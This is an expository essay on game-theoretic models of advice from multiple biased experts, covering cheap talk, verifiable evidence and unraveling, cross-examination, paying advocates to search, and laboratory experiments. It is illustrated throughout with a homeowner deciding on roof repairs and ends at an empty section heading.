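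Every combination of letter and number matches a real stretch of the scale, so the reports can't contradict each other. Each man also strictly prefers honesty, so he stays honest if the chance that the other has been to the wrong house is small enough. With seven letters and seven numbers, the same biases would still allow 49 stretches of about $200 each. The scale has to be long compared with the biases, because any change of letter or number must overshoot the figure the man wants. With the earlier bias of $1,000, a $10,000 scale is too short. On a long enough scale, the homeowner can get as close to the exact figure as she likes but never reach it, which makes the result consistent with Battaglini's. She needs to know only an upper limit on the biases, not their direction.

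If she could commit to a response in advance, she would not need a code. Ambrus and Lu note that she could threaten to pick one end of the scale at random whenever the experts' figures differ. In the roof example, a coin toss between no work and $10,000 of work would keep opposed experts honest for any bias below $5,000. If each man had a 1 in 100 chance of making a mistake, she would have to carry out the threat on about one roof in fifty.

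The code works poorly with ordinary measurement error. Suppose the roof needs about $3,750, the boundary between B3 and C4, and the two men's measurements differ by $20. The roofer may report B and the assessor 4, and B4 means a roof that needs about $5,940. Both men can foresee this problem near every boundary, so they second-guess each other, and the whole code can break down.

Ambrus and Lu offer two repairs. In the first, an impartial mediator collects both measurements privately and passes them on to the principal if they could belong to the same roof. If they couldn't, the mediator sends a random pair instead, drawn from a distribution so wide that the experts' expected loss is infinite. This requires an unbounded scale. The second repair has two rounds. One expert first announces where the boundaries lie, choosing them so that everything the other might have measured falls within a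 single stretch. Then each expert reports his half of the code. This works on a long bounded scale, but for fewer kinds of error. Both repairs require the parties to know how far apart two honest measurements can be.

In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004), Battaglini found that experts with noisy information never reveal everything, but that the outcome approaches the ideal as their information becomes more precise. The outcome also approaches the ideal as the number of experts grows, even if each remains quite unreliable and all have similar biases. Ambrus and Lu object that the model assumes the principal starts with no idea which states are likely.

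### Biases the principal has to guess

Battaglini's recipe requires the homeowner to know the exact direction of each bias. Suppose she takes the builder's bias for (1, 1) when it is really (1, 0.5), and the roofer gives the true total. The builder will then put the roof at 3.25 instead of 3. If his bias is (10, 5), which has the same direction as (1, 0.5), he will put the roof at 5.5. The size of a bias therefore matters only when she has its direction wrong.

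Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, studied a principal who knows only a range of possible directions for the advisers' biases, knows no limit on their sizes, and can't choose just any policy. Their solution is the *min rule*. Suppose the homeowner knows only that neither contractor would ever want too little spent on the roof or the walls. She asks each for both figures and orders the smaller amount for each part. If one contractor tells the truth, the other can lower the order but can't raise it. For example, if the house needs (3, 5), a false report of (6, 5) leaves the order at (3, 5), while (2, 9) changes it to (2, 5), which is worse for anyone who leans toward spending.

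This extends the one-issue rule for two contractors who both want too much. If their reports differ slightly, the order is also only slightly smaller. But Meyer and colleagues do not model the mistakes themselves, and Battaglini had already noted that the one-issue version fails if experts sometimes make mistakes. If two figures differ because one contractor went to the wrong house, she has no reason to believe the lower one.

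The rule may also fail when there are limits on what she can order. Suppose a renovation grant obliges her to spend at least $4,000 in total. One contractor reports (1, 3) and the other (3, 1). To deter every bias they might have, she would have to spend no more than $1,000 on each part of the house, but that would fall short of the grant's minimum. Meyer and colleagues proved that in their setting, with two issues, if the min rule can't reveal everything, no other method can.

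Under fairly general conditions, she can learn everything without knowing the directions of the contractors' biases, provided that full revelation would be possible for every pair of directions in the range if she knew the pair. But she does need to know which side each man is on. If a contractor might want either far too much or far too little, any change in the order that punishes him in one case rewards him in the other. She would then need some limit on the size of his bias, as Ambrus and Lu's code does.

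## What changes when claims can be checked but facts can be left out?

In the models so far, the homeowner can rely only on her advisers' words, and she must know something about their biases to interpret them. She needs to know much less about those biases if she can ask for checkable evidence such as photographs, because an adviser can mislead her only by leaving some out.

Suppose the salesman, who always wants the largest possible order, can either prove exactly how much work the roof needs or keep quiet. If his customer responds to silence by ordering $5,000 of work, he will document every roof that needs more than that and keep quiet about the rest. Silence then means that the roof needs between nothing and $5,000 of work, so she should order $2,500. But then he will document every roof that needs more than $2,500, and she should cut her order again. The order that follows silence keeps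 halving toward zero, so he ends up documenting every roof, and she learns how much work each one needs even though her only adviser is extremely biased.

Economists call this *unraveling*. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) traces it to Paul Milgrom's 1981 article *Good News and Bad News*. The homeowner doesn't need a second adviser if she assumes that anything the salesman doesn't show her is as bad for his case as it could be. In practice, this means paying only for damage she has seen in a photograph.

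### Silence with an innocent explanation

A trusting homeowner stops the chain at its first step. If she treats silence as uninformative and keeps ordering $5,000, the salesman stays silent about every roof that needs less. Her expected loss is then 0.0417, half of what it would be with no adviser.

A suspicious homeowner can also fail if she doesn't know what evidence exists. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that rain kept the salesman off the roof, so that he has no photographs. His silence may now be innocent. If y is her order after silence, it should equal the average need of the roofs that produce silence, which are all roofs on rainy days and roofs below y on dry ones:

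y = (0.1 × ½ + 0.9 × y × y/2) / (0.1 + 0.9 × y), which gives y ≈ 0.24.

So on dry days he hides the condition of every roof that needs less than about $2,400 of work, and even a sound roof gets a $2,400 job. Her loss is 0.0192, even though she reasons correctly throughout.

An assessor now joins the salesman. She wants the smallest possible order and also has a 1 in 10 chance of having no photographs. Whatever the homeowner orders after silence, the salesman wants to document the roofs that need more and the assessor those that need less. Silence therefore gives the homeowner no reason to lean either way, and she orders $5,000. Silence occurs for only a tenth of roofs, so her loss falls to 0.1 × 1/12, or 0.0083. The trusting homeowner does just as well, because she would have ordered $5,000 after silence anyway.

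### Someone who wants to correct the mistake, and can

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated principal, who knows which facts matter and what the parties want, may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated principal, whom Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, describe as becoming informed only if someone supplies the information. But competition can make up for her lack of sophistication if, whenever she would decide wrongly, at least one party prefers the right decision and has the evidence to bring it about.

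When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, at least one of them wants to correct each mistake. The same is true if the principal is trying to maximize the parties' combined welfare, because a wrong decision gives them a lower total than the right one would, so at least one of them is worse off.

Suppose a trusting homeowner starts from a standard $3,000 job and adjusts it for whatever she is shown. There are three facts to find: rotten boards add $3,000, a cracked chimney adds $1,000, and an old invoice proving that the back slope was new last year takes off $2,000. Given all three, the right order is $5,000.

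| Who advises her | What they show | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Salesman and assessor, each with all three facts | Boards, chimney, invoice | $5,000 |
| Salesman alone, with all three facts | Boards, chimney | $7,000 |
| Both, but the assessor has no copy of the invoice | Boards, chimney | $7,000 |
| Both, but the salesman could not reach the boards | Chimney, invoice | $2,000 |
| Two salesmen, each with all three facts | Boards, chimney | $7,000 |

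When the assessor has no copy of the invoice, only the salesman can correct the order, and he doesn't want to. The assessor does want to correct it, but his opposing interest doesn't help without access to the evidence.

Suspicion could help the homeowner if she knew the age of the back slope mattered. She could then demand proof that it was old, and take off $2,000 if the salesman produced none. But if the slope was old and he had no proof, she would be taking $2,000 off a job that needed it. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that without the right kind of opposition, only competition and sophisticated skepticism together are enough.

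The homeowner learned nothing from two extremists under cheap talk. But when both men have access to the same evidence and she can check it, extreme and opposite biases help her, because any wrong order hurts one of them. She doesn't have to know how biased either man is.

### A claim and the evidence against it

The assessor may be able to prove that a particular figure is wrong, but not what the roof needs. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) found that surprisingly little proof is needed when the speakers' preferences conflict. In *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) illustrates this with a judge who must set damages.

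Suppose the possible awards are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The claimant wants the highest award and the defendant the lowest, and both know the correct amount. The claimant has no evidence. The defendant can prove that any single wrong amount is wrong, but nothing more, and the judge has time to hear only two statements.

The judge does far better to let the claimant name a figure and the defendant reply than to take both exhibits from the defendant, even though only the defendant has evidence. Each exhibit rules out one amount, and in any equilibrium some pair of exhibits leaves her with at least 998 possibilities. When the claimant names a figure, she accepts it unless the defendant disproves it, in which case she awards the minimum. If the correct award is 400 and the claimant says 700, the defendant disproves 700 and the claimant gets 1. The claimant therefore says 400, which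 nobody can disprove. Lipman points out that the claimant's unsupported word followed by one exhibit is more useful to the judge than 500 exhibits from the defendant.

Lipman and Seppi generalized this into a rule called "believe unless refuted". The principal provisionally accepts a claim until someone refutes it and replaces it with another, and she adopts the last unrefuted claim as her conclusion. The rule requires that every expert get a turn and that, for any two conclusions she might reach, some expert prefer the first and some expert prefer the second. She doesn't have to know which experts these are.

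Claims also need supporting evidence, because some false claims can't be refuted. Suppose a photograph can show that boards are rotten, but no photograph can show that there are no others. If three boards are rotten and the salesman says five, the assessor can't refute him. The decision-maker must therefore require anyone who says five to show five. If five are rotten and the assessor says three, he can show three, but the salesman can refute him by showing all five.

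Lipman and Seppi call the exact condition on the evidence *refutability*. Let M(s) be the evidence available when the true state is s, and let B(s) be the set of items in M(s) that would not be available in any state whose evidence is only a part of M(s). An expert who claims s must present an item from B(s). Refutability requires that, for any other state s′ whose evidence does not include all of M(s), B(s) contains at least one item that could not exist in s′. In the example of the rotten boards, B(5) consists of a picture of five.

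The proof is short. Suppose a debate ended in a false conclusion. Some expert would have preferred the truth. At his turn, he could have stated it with evidence that met the requirement and refuted the standing claim, and nobody could have refuted him afterwards. Since he would have gained by doing this, the debate could not have been in equilibrium. Lipman's version assumes that all the experts have the same evidence. Without that assumption, the expert who wants to correct the mistake may again be unable to.

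Time limits can also prevent full revelation. Lipman describes a model by Glazer and Rubinstein in which five points are in dispute, each favoring one of two debaters, and the listener wants to know who has the majority. Each debater has time to prove only one point in his own favor. Under the best rule, the listener treats the first debater's point as a code for the claim that a particular set of three points favors him, and the second debater defeats that claim by proving a point from the set. Five points cannot stand for all ten possible sets of three, so the rule still gives the wrong answer in 3 of the 32 possible cases. If the first debater could also say in words which points favored him, the second could expose any false claim by refuting one of them, and the errors would disappear.

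### Experts who choose what to investigate

So far the experts have known the facts before deciding what to disclose. An expert can also commit to disclosing the findings before he knows them, for example by hiring an independent surveyor whose report goes straight to the homeowner. He chooses what the surveyor examines, but he can't suppress an unwelcome result.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked whether the principal learns more from such experts when they compete than when they collude by choosing the investigations that maximize their combined payoff. They found a condition under which competition never yields strictly less information than collusion, whatever the experts want. Each expert must be able to bring about by himself any more informative outcome available to the group, whatever the others are doing. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), who build on this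 work in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, note that this condition, called *Blackwell-connectedness*, is necessary as well as sufficient.

An expert can add information to what the others provide but can't take any away. Suppose competition produced less information than collusion would. Under the condition, each expert could bring about the collusive outcome alone. In equilibrium none of them gains by doing that, so each is at least as well off under competition. But then, ties aside, the collusive outcome can't maximize their combined payoff.

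The condition fails if each expert can investigate only part of the problem. Suppose a roofer can commission a survey of the roof and a builder a survey of the walls. On average, a roof survey would cost the roofer $200 in lost business and bring the builder $300, while a wall survey would cost the builder $200 and bring the roofer $300. If they colluded, they would commission both surveys and each gain $100. Acting separately, neither will commission the survey that loses him money, so the homeowner learns nothing. If each man could survey either part of the house, the roofer would commission the wall survey and the builder the roof survey, and the homeowner would learn as much as under collusion.

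Gentzkow and Kamenica also assumed that the experts choose their investigations simultaneously and don't randomize. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders*, gave counterexamples in which adding an expert reduces the information revealed. This can happen if the experts choose in turn, randomize, or have to produce findings that are independent of one another.

The roof example also shows the harm from moving in turn. Suppose a roofer would gain $300 on average from a moisture survey, and would commission one if he were the only expert. An assessor moves after him. If a survey were public, the assessor would want the whole roof opened up, which would leave the roofer $500 worse off than if nobody had investigated. Without a survey, the assessor would rather leave the roof closed. The roofer therefore commissions nothing, and the homeowner learns less than she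 would have without the assessor. If both experts chose at the same time, both doing nothing would not be an equilibrium, because the roofer would gain by commissioning the survey.

### When speaking or lying costs money

Unraveling also depends on disclosure being free. In Emons and Fluet's model, two parties know the true state and want to move the decision in opposite directions, and either can prove the state at a cost. Suppose that documenting a roof costs the salesman or the assessor as much as a $1,000 change in the order is worth to him. If silence leads to a $5,000 order, neither will document a roof that needs between $4,000 and $6,000, because the correction would be worth less than the documentation costs. In general, both parties stay silent when the order needed differs from the default by less than the disclosure cost of the party who would benefit from the correction.

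The principal can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one of the parties. If she won't listen to the assessor, she holds the salesman's silence against him, as in unraveling, so he has more reason to speak. When all roofs are equally likely, refusing doesn't help her. The silent band moves to the bottom of the scale, where it runs from zero to $2,000, but its width stays the same, and her loss is 0.0007 either way.

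But suppose middling roofs are more common, with the likelihood rising steadily from zero at either end of the scale to a peak at $5,000. With both parties heard, the silent band contains 36 percent of all roofs and her loss is 0.0011. With the assessor barred, she orders $2,000 after silence, so the salesman documents every roof that needs more than $3,000. That leaves only 18 percent of roofs undocumented, and her loss falls to 0.0009. When the assessor was also heard, the salesman could keep quiet about a $5,500 roof because she ordered $5,000 after silence.

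*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* concludes that when disclosing evidence is costly, more disclosure by one expert can weaken another's incentive to disclose, and an additional expert can leave the principal worse off. When concealing or falsifying evidence is costly instead, disclosure by one expert can strengthen the other's incentive to disclose, and an additional expert does not leave the principal worse off.

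Emons and Fluet had also studied parties who can falsify evidence at a cost, and found that each has less incentive to fabricate when it faces an opponent than when it is the only one heard. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, they found that the two parties never both testify in equilibrium. A party testifies when the facts strongly favor it, and neither testifies when the facts are close to what the arbiter expected. The paper gives sufficient conditions for it to be better that the parties control who testifies, and for it to be better that the arbiter does.

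### Cross-examination

A party that suspects its opponent of hiding something can cross-examine them, but Fluet and Lanzi found that, without a safeguard, cross-examination makes rulings less accurate. Their finding contrasts with the view of the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant each spend money looking for evidence. There is always one suggestive piece, and there may be a second that settles the case. A party that finds the evidence can withhold either piece but can't forge one. If the plaintiff presents only the suggestive piece and the defendant has nothing to answer it with, the judge can't tell whether the plaintiff is hiding a second piece. Without questioning, she finds for the plaintiff because the risk of concealment is small enough.

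The defendant's lawyer then cross-examines the plaintiff. His questions can produce answers that look suspicious, but they can't prove whether the plaintiff is concealing evidence. The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, so he makes the questioning as harsh as he can while the judge is still willing to rule against a plaintiff who fails. The judge takes this harshness into account. At the harshest level she will accept, a plaintiff who fails is exactly as likely to deserve to win as to lose, so ruling against him is no more accurate than ruling for him. If the evidence stays the same, cross-examination therefore leaves the number of errors unchanged, but some errors that would have hurt the defendant hurt the plaintiff instead.

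The parties also search less for evidence. The defendant can rely on questioning instead, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that questioning may undermine. In the paper's numerical example, the defendant's chance of finding the evidence falls from 50 to 31 percent and the plaintiff's from 86 to 79 percent, so the judge makes more mistakes overall.

The safeguard is *redirect examination*, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions after a damaging cross-examination. He can ask the question that the cross-examiner avoided because it would let the witness explain himself. If some of the answers counted as failures are only weak signs of concealment, he can separate them from the rest and restore the plaintiff's credibility. The cross-examiner foresees this and asks only questions on which a failure is good evidence of concealment. The result is the same as if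 the judge had examined the witness herself with the same questions available.

Fluet and Lanzi compared the procedures using two sets of possible questions. With the second set, plaintiffs look evasive more often, whether or not they are hiding anything.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
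| First set, cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| First set, with redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Second set, cross-examination only | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Second set, with redirect | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

A judge who could see all the evidence herself would be right 85 percent of the time. The percentages follow from values that Fluet and Lanzi chose for illustration, so they are not estimates for any real court. But cross-examination without redirect always does harm in the model, even if the defendant's lawyer refuses on principle to question a plaintiff he knows to be honest.

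Redirect does not always improve on having no questioning. With the second set of questions, the judge makes better use of any evidence the plaintiff finds, but the plaintiff finds it only 83 percent of the time instead of 86, which makes her rulings slightly less accurate.

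## Do advocates search harder than a neutral investigator?

Someone has to look for evidence before anyone can show or hide it. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the parties searched less when they could also win through cross-examination, and the judge made more mistakes. A homeowner who hires people to inspect her roof has a similar problem, because she can't see how hard they look.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* how a principal should pay for such a search. They found that she can do better by hiring two people to argue opposite sides than by hiring one person to look into both, even if nobody she hires cares what she decides.

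Suppose the homeowner is planning a standard $5,000 job. Hidden rot would justify an $8,000 job, and a recent repair would justify a $2,000 one. If she sees evidence of both or of neither, she orders the standard job, which is the *status quo*, the decision that stands if no case for change succeeds. The bigger job is *cause* A and the smaller job is *cause* B. Investigating a cause takes a surveyor effort worth K, here $100, and produces evidence for it with probability x, here 0.3.

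She can't see effort, so she can't pay for it. The model assumes that she can't pay for evidence either. She will recognize it when she sees it, but she can't describe it in advance in a contract that a court could enforce. A court can check her decision, so she can offer only bonuses that depend on it.

### Two surveyors or one

She could hire one surveyor to look for rot and another to look for a repair, and promise each a bonus w if his own cause wins. The first surveyor wins if he finds rot and his colleague finds no repair, which happens with probability x(1 − x). To make the search worth his while, she must offer

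w = K/[x(1 − x)],

or $476. He collects it 21 percent of the time, so his expected pay is $100, exactly the cost of his effort. The two advocates together cost her $200, and nobody would make both searches for less.

Now suppose she asks one neutral surveyor to investigate both causes, and offers him a bonus whenever she departs from the standard job.

| What he investigates | Chance of a bonus | Expected gain after effort, $476 bonus | Expected gain after effort, $833 bonus |
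|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| One cause | 0.30 | $43 | $150 |
| Both causes | 0.42 | $0 | $150 |

For $476 he investigates one cause and goes home. The first search gives him a 0.30 chance of a bonus, but the second adds only 0.12. With probability x(1 − x) it produces the only evidence and wins him the bonus, but with probability x² it cancels what he has already found and loses it. He makes both searches only if [x(1 − x) − x²]w is at least K, so she must offer

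w = K/[x(1 − 2x)],

or $833. He collects this with probability 2x(1 − x), so she expects to pay 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x), which is $350. In units of K, the advocates cost 2 and the neutral investigator 3.5.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Two advocates | One neutral investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $200 | $225 |
| 0.2 | $200 | $267 |
| 0.3 | $200 | $350 |
| 0.4 | $200 | $600 |
| 0.45 | $200 | $1,100 |
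| 0.5 or more | $200 | No bonus works |

The better the neutral surveyor is at finding evidence, the more she has to pay him to search both sides. Once x reaches one half, the second search is at least as likely to cost him the bonus as to win it.

Unequal bonuses don't help either. Let a and b be how much more he earns from the bigger and smaller jobs than from the standard one. He adds a search for a repair to a search for rot only if x[(1 − x)b − xa] ≥ K, and adds a search for rot to a search for a repair only if x[(1 − x)a − xb] ≥ K. Adding the two conditions gives x(1 − 2x)(a + b) ≥ 2K. This cannot hold at x = ½, and above ½ it requires a + b to be negative, in which case he would rather not search at all.

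Even the $350 figure holds only if he makes both searches before he learns the result of either. If he looks for rot first and finds it, he already has his $833, and he can only lose it by looking for a repair. No decision-based bonus solves this. She would have to pay more for the standard job than for the bigger one to keep him working after he finds rot, and more for the smaller job than for the standard one to keep him working after he finds none. But then finding rot could only reduce his pay, so he would skip that search.

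This problem arises even if the neutral surveyor is neither lazy nor dishonest, because the homeowner orders the same $5,000 job whether the surveyor finds two important facts or does no work.

### Paying for evidence, and hiring partisans

If she could pay for evidence directly, she would promise K/x, or $333, for each piece. A single surveyor would then make both searches for an expected $200, and the advantage of advocates would disappear. The argument for using advocates is therefore weakest where the parties can specify in advance what counts as evidence. It would be easy to specify a dated repair invoice in a contract, but hard to specify a persuasive case about how long old timber is likely to last.

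There is still reason to use advocates. In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) extended the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision. Kim found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates, and that the principal prefers partisan advocacy to the other arrangements.

In the roof example, she can save money if the person looking for rot has a stake in her decision. Suppose he is a roofer who gains $200 if she orders the bigger job and loses $200 if she orders the smaller one. Evidence of rot is now useful to him even if his rival has found a repair, because it restores the standard job. A bonus of $190 is enough to make him search, and his expected pay falls from $100 to $40. If she asked him to investigate both causes, she would save nothing, because he would accept $200 less for the bigger job but need $200 more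 for the smaller one.

### Hiding and forging

Dewatripont and Tirole's simplest model assumes that nobody can hide or forge evidence, and that a surveyor looking for one kind of evidence never finds the other kind. But suppose the surveyor looking for rot finds the repair invoice in the loft. As an advocate, he leaves it there. If he has found no rot and his colleague hasn't found an invoice, the client orders a $5,000 job when a $2,000 one would do. A neutral surveyor would have shown her the invoice, because he would earn a bonus for it.

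The neutral surveyor hides evidence in a different case. If he finds both rot and a repair, he can suppress one and get his bonus for the other. This would happen on 9 percent of roofs, and each time the order would be $3,000 too high or too low. Being able to hide evidence also makes him easier to motivate, because a second find can no longer lose him the bonus for the first. If he still has to make both searches before seeing any results, the $476 bonus is now enough, and she expects to pay him $243 instead of $350. She therefore saves about $107 per roof but gets a seriously wrong order on 9 percent of them.

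Advocates can also monitor each other. Palumbo (2004), in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, found that this reduces the scope for manipulation better than penalties for detected manipulation or a separate agency that monitors a nonpartisan investigator.

Another remedy is to give the decision-maker less discretion. Palumbo found that tighter rules make decisions more rigid but allow an unbiased investigator to report truthfully. Whether an investigator under tighter rules is better than advocates with a freer decision-maker depends on how likely a search is to succeed. Palumbo uses this to explain why civil-law countries generally have judge-led investigations while common-law countries rely on opposing parties.

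Forgery is harder to deal with because a bonus that rewards genuine evidence rewards a convincing fake equally. A search that costs $100 and succeeds three times in ten costs $333 per find on average. If a surveyor can fake a convincing photograph for less than this average, K/x, he never has a reason to search, however large the bonus. The same is true of a neutral surveyor and of one she pays by the piece. An opponent may still weaken the incentive to falsify, as Emons and Fluet found, but the case for using advocates as searchers depends on forgery being expensive.

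### Searching in turn

The $200 price for two advocates also depends on each having only one chance to search. Beniers and colleagues gave them two periods in which to search and found that the principal then has to pay them more than their effort costs.

Suppose each surveyor can search for two days at a cost of $100 a day, and one finds rot on the first day. His colleague can no longer win the smaller job. The best he can do is find a repair and bring the order back to the standard $5,000 job. If the standard job pays him nothing, he stops looking. To keep him searching, she must pay him something for that job, but then she also owes him the money when neither man has found anything.

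The second day's search is also less likely to succeed than the first. Suppose that half of all roofs have rot, and that a day's search finds existing rot 60 percent of the time. The first day then has a 30 percent chance of success. If it finds nothing, the second day has only a 17 percent chance, because the failed search makes it less likely that the roof has rot. A bonus large enough to justify the second day overpays a surveyor who succeeds on the first.

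Beniers and colleagues show that the cheapest contract pays each advocate K/x̂ if the status quo stands and 2K/x̂ if his own cause wins, where x̂ is that second-day chance. In this example, the payments are $583 and $1,167. The homeowner expects to pay the two men $1,167 in total for effort worth $340.

If the surveyor looking for rot finishes before the second surveyor starts, she can base the second surveyor's contract on what the first found. She pays him for restoring the standard job if there is rot, and for winning the smaller job if there is none. Either way, he earns money only by finding a repair, so she is in effect paying for evidence, although his contract ties his pay only to the decision.

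| Arrangement | Time taken | Chance of finding evidence for each cause | Expected total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search at once, two days each | 2 days | 42% | $1,167 |
| One after the other, one day each | 2 days | 30% | $200 |
| One after the other, two days each | 4 days | 42% | $490 |

Taking turns saves money but either takes longer or produces less information. She can't get the same saving by letting both men start at once and rewriting their contracts after the first day, because they would foresee the new offer and put off their work until she made it. A third surveyor could solve that problem, since she could hire him for the second day only after one of the others had found something.

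Beniers and colleagues see this sequence in European budgeting, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. They also note that taking turns has a simpler advantage when there are only two options. If the homeowner were choosing between the standard job and a bigger one, she could wait to see evidence of rot before paying anyone to look for evidence against it.

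### Experts with their own reasons to search

A salesman and an insurer's assessor care about the decision-maker's order even without a bonus, and she may have no way to pay either of them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) found in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that adding an expert in this situation makes each one search less, whether their aims are alike or opposed. She can end up worse off than with one expert.

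Suppose a roof is equally likely to be sound, needing no work, or rotten, needing $10,000 of work. The homeowner orders work in proportion to the probability of rot. Without advice she orders $5,000, and her expected loss is 0.25. The salesman wants the largest possible order. He can search for proof of the roof's condition, and a search that succeeds with probability p costs him as much as p² × $2,600 of extra orders would be worth to him. He shows her proof of rot but hides proof of soundness, so when he shows her nothing, she can't tell whether he is hiding proof or found none.

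When he is the only advocate, he searches hard enough to succeed 80 percent of the time. His silence is therefore very suspicious, so she orders only $1,667 of work if he presents no proof. Proof that the roof is rotten would get him an extra $8,333 of work.

Suppose an assessor who wants the smallest order can search on the same terms as the salesman. If both are silent, the buyer orders $5,000. Proof of rot now raises the order by only $5,000, so the salesman searches less, and so does the assessor.

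| Who advises her | Each one's chance of getting proof | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.250 |
| One salesman | 80% | 0.083 |
| A salesman and an assessor | 48% | 0.130 |
| Two salesmen | 42% | 0.127 |

When the roof is rotten but the salesman has no proof of it, her suspicion of him is mistaken. The assessor's failure to produce proof that the roof is sound partly corrects that mistake, and a second salesman might correct it by producing proof that the roof is rotten. Either way, the first salesman loses less by having no proof. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved the general principle in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects better evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to his own on average.

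Adding a second expert can also help her. If searching cost twice as much, the salesman alone would succeed only 28 percent of the time. With the assessor present, each would succeed 24 percent of the time, and her loss would fall from 0.209 to 0.190, because the assessor would add a second search while hardly discouraging the salesman's. The result that experts discourage each other also depends on their payoffs changing in proportion to her belief. Showing evidence is free in this model, so the harm from discouraged searching is separate from the harm that disclosure costs can cause.

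A rival discourages search in Dewatripont and Tirole's model too. A surveyor needs a bonus of $333 to look for rot if no colleague can contradict him, and $476 if one can. But the homeowner sets this bonus and can increase it until he searches again. She can't control how much a salesman gains from a bigger roof or an insurer from a smaller bill. I think this makes the case for advocates much stronger when the principal designs their pay than when she just invites interested parties to take part.

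The salesman searches because he can hide what he finds, so punishing him for hiding evidence would discourage him from searching. If he had to publish everything he found, he would expect an order of $10,000 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages $5,000, which is what he would get without searching, so he wouldn't search. In *Investment in Concealable Information*, an earlier version of this work, Xu and Suen (2012) showed that a higher cost of hiding evidence always reduces a lone expert's search. They cite a similar finding that drug companies may not run clinical trials at all if they must disclose the results.

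Suppose that hiding proof costs the salesman as much as a $1,000 cut in the order. His chance of getting proof falls from 80 to 58 percent. He still hides every proof of soundness, because she now has more reason to believe that a silent salesman has found nothing, and orders about $2,960 instead of $1,667. Her expected loss rises from 0.083 to 0.148. (Xu and Suen proved that she always loses from a higher penalty if the cost of searching is quadratic, as it is here.)

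An adviser who shares the principal's goals can also have a reason to search if he starts with a different belief about the facts. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), the more their initial beliefs differ, the harder the adviser searches, partly in the hope of persuading the principal, and the less willing he is to show her what he finds.

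## What happened when people played these roles?

The models assume that everyone correctly predicts what the others will do. Experimenters can test how well people do this because they set the biases, pay people according to the decision, and know the true state, which outsiders seldom learn in a real legislature or court.

Battaglini and colleagues ran an experiment much like the roof example. In each round, a computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed it to the advisers. Each adviser reported a number to the principal, who then chose one. The first adviser wanted her choice to be 10 points above the true number, or 20 points in the high-bias sessions. The second adviser, if there was one, wanted it to be the same distance below the true number. Everyone knew the biases. The 320 students in the main experiment, all in Hong Kong, kept the same role for 30 rounds, and the computer reshuffled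 their partners every round.

Some principals could choose any number. Others could only accept the first adviser's proposal or keep a status quo of 50, while the second adviser commented. The table shows the principals' average losses in squared points, which are their payoffs with the sign reversed. Dividing by 10,000 converts these losses to the units of the roof example. Where a cell has two predictions, Gilligan and Krehbiel's comes first and Krishna and Morgan's second.

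| Arrangement | Low bias, predicted | Low bias, observed | High bias, predicted | High bias, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, free choice | 308 | 134.12 | 608 | 383.08 |
| Two advisers, free choice | 53 or 0 | 94.42 | 427 or 0 | 307.40 |
| Two advisers, restricted choice | 73 or 13 | 131.18 | 187 or 107 | 368.49 |

A principal who ignored all advice and always chose 50 would have lost 833 on average, so advice helped in every arrangement.

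Lone advisers revealed much more than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, a low-bias adviser can credibly say only "low" or "high", but the principals' choices rose with the true number along the whole scale. Economists call this *overcommunication*, and it is a common finding in experiments with one adviser. It also narrowed the gap between listening and delegating. If the adviser had made the decision himself, the principal would have lost 93 points at low bias and 347 at high bias, since he couldn't go above 100. In theory she would lose 308 and 608 points by listening to him instead, but in practice she lost 134 and 383.

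Because one adviser already revealed so much, a second had less to add. Adding a second adviser reduced the principal's loss by 30 percent at low bias and 20 percent at high bias, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that second advisers are useless, because the test compared only four groups with one adviser and four with two. At high bias, three of the four groups with two advisers did better than every group with one, yet the difference was still not significant. But the benefit was clearly much smaller than predicted. At low bias, a second adviser was predicted to reduce the principal's loss by at least 255 points but reduced it by only about 40.

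The experiment suggests that people come closer to Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium than to full revelation, though the fit is only rough. Full revelation would have kept the principal's loss at zero, but with two advisers and free choice, the loss more than tripled when the bias doubled, a significant increase. Many principals also chose 50 when the true number was near the middle of the scale, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predict. However, their equilibrium implies that the loss should rise eightfold, and at high bias principals did better than it predicts.

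When principals had a restricted choice, the first adviser usually proposed what he wanted himself. His proposal was within half a point of his own ideal about 70 percent of the time at low bias and 53 percent at high bias. Only about 3 percent of proposals were that close to the truth. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium predicts this, but in Krishna and Morgan's, he proposes the principal's ideal for most states. In one variant, the second adviser could comment with a range instead of a single number. At low bias, the principal's loss then fell to 75, significantly less than with one adviser.

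### When the advisers contradict each other

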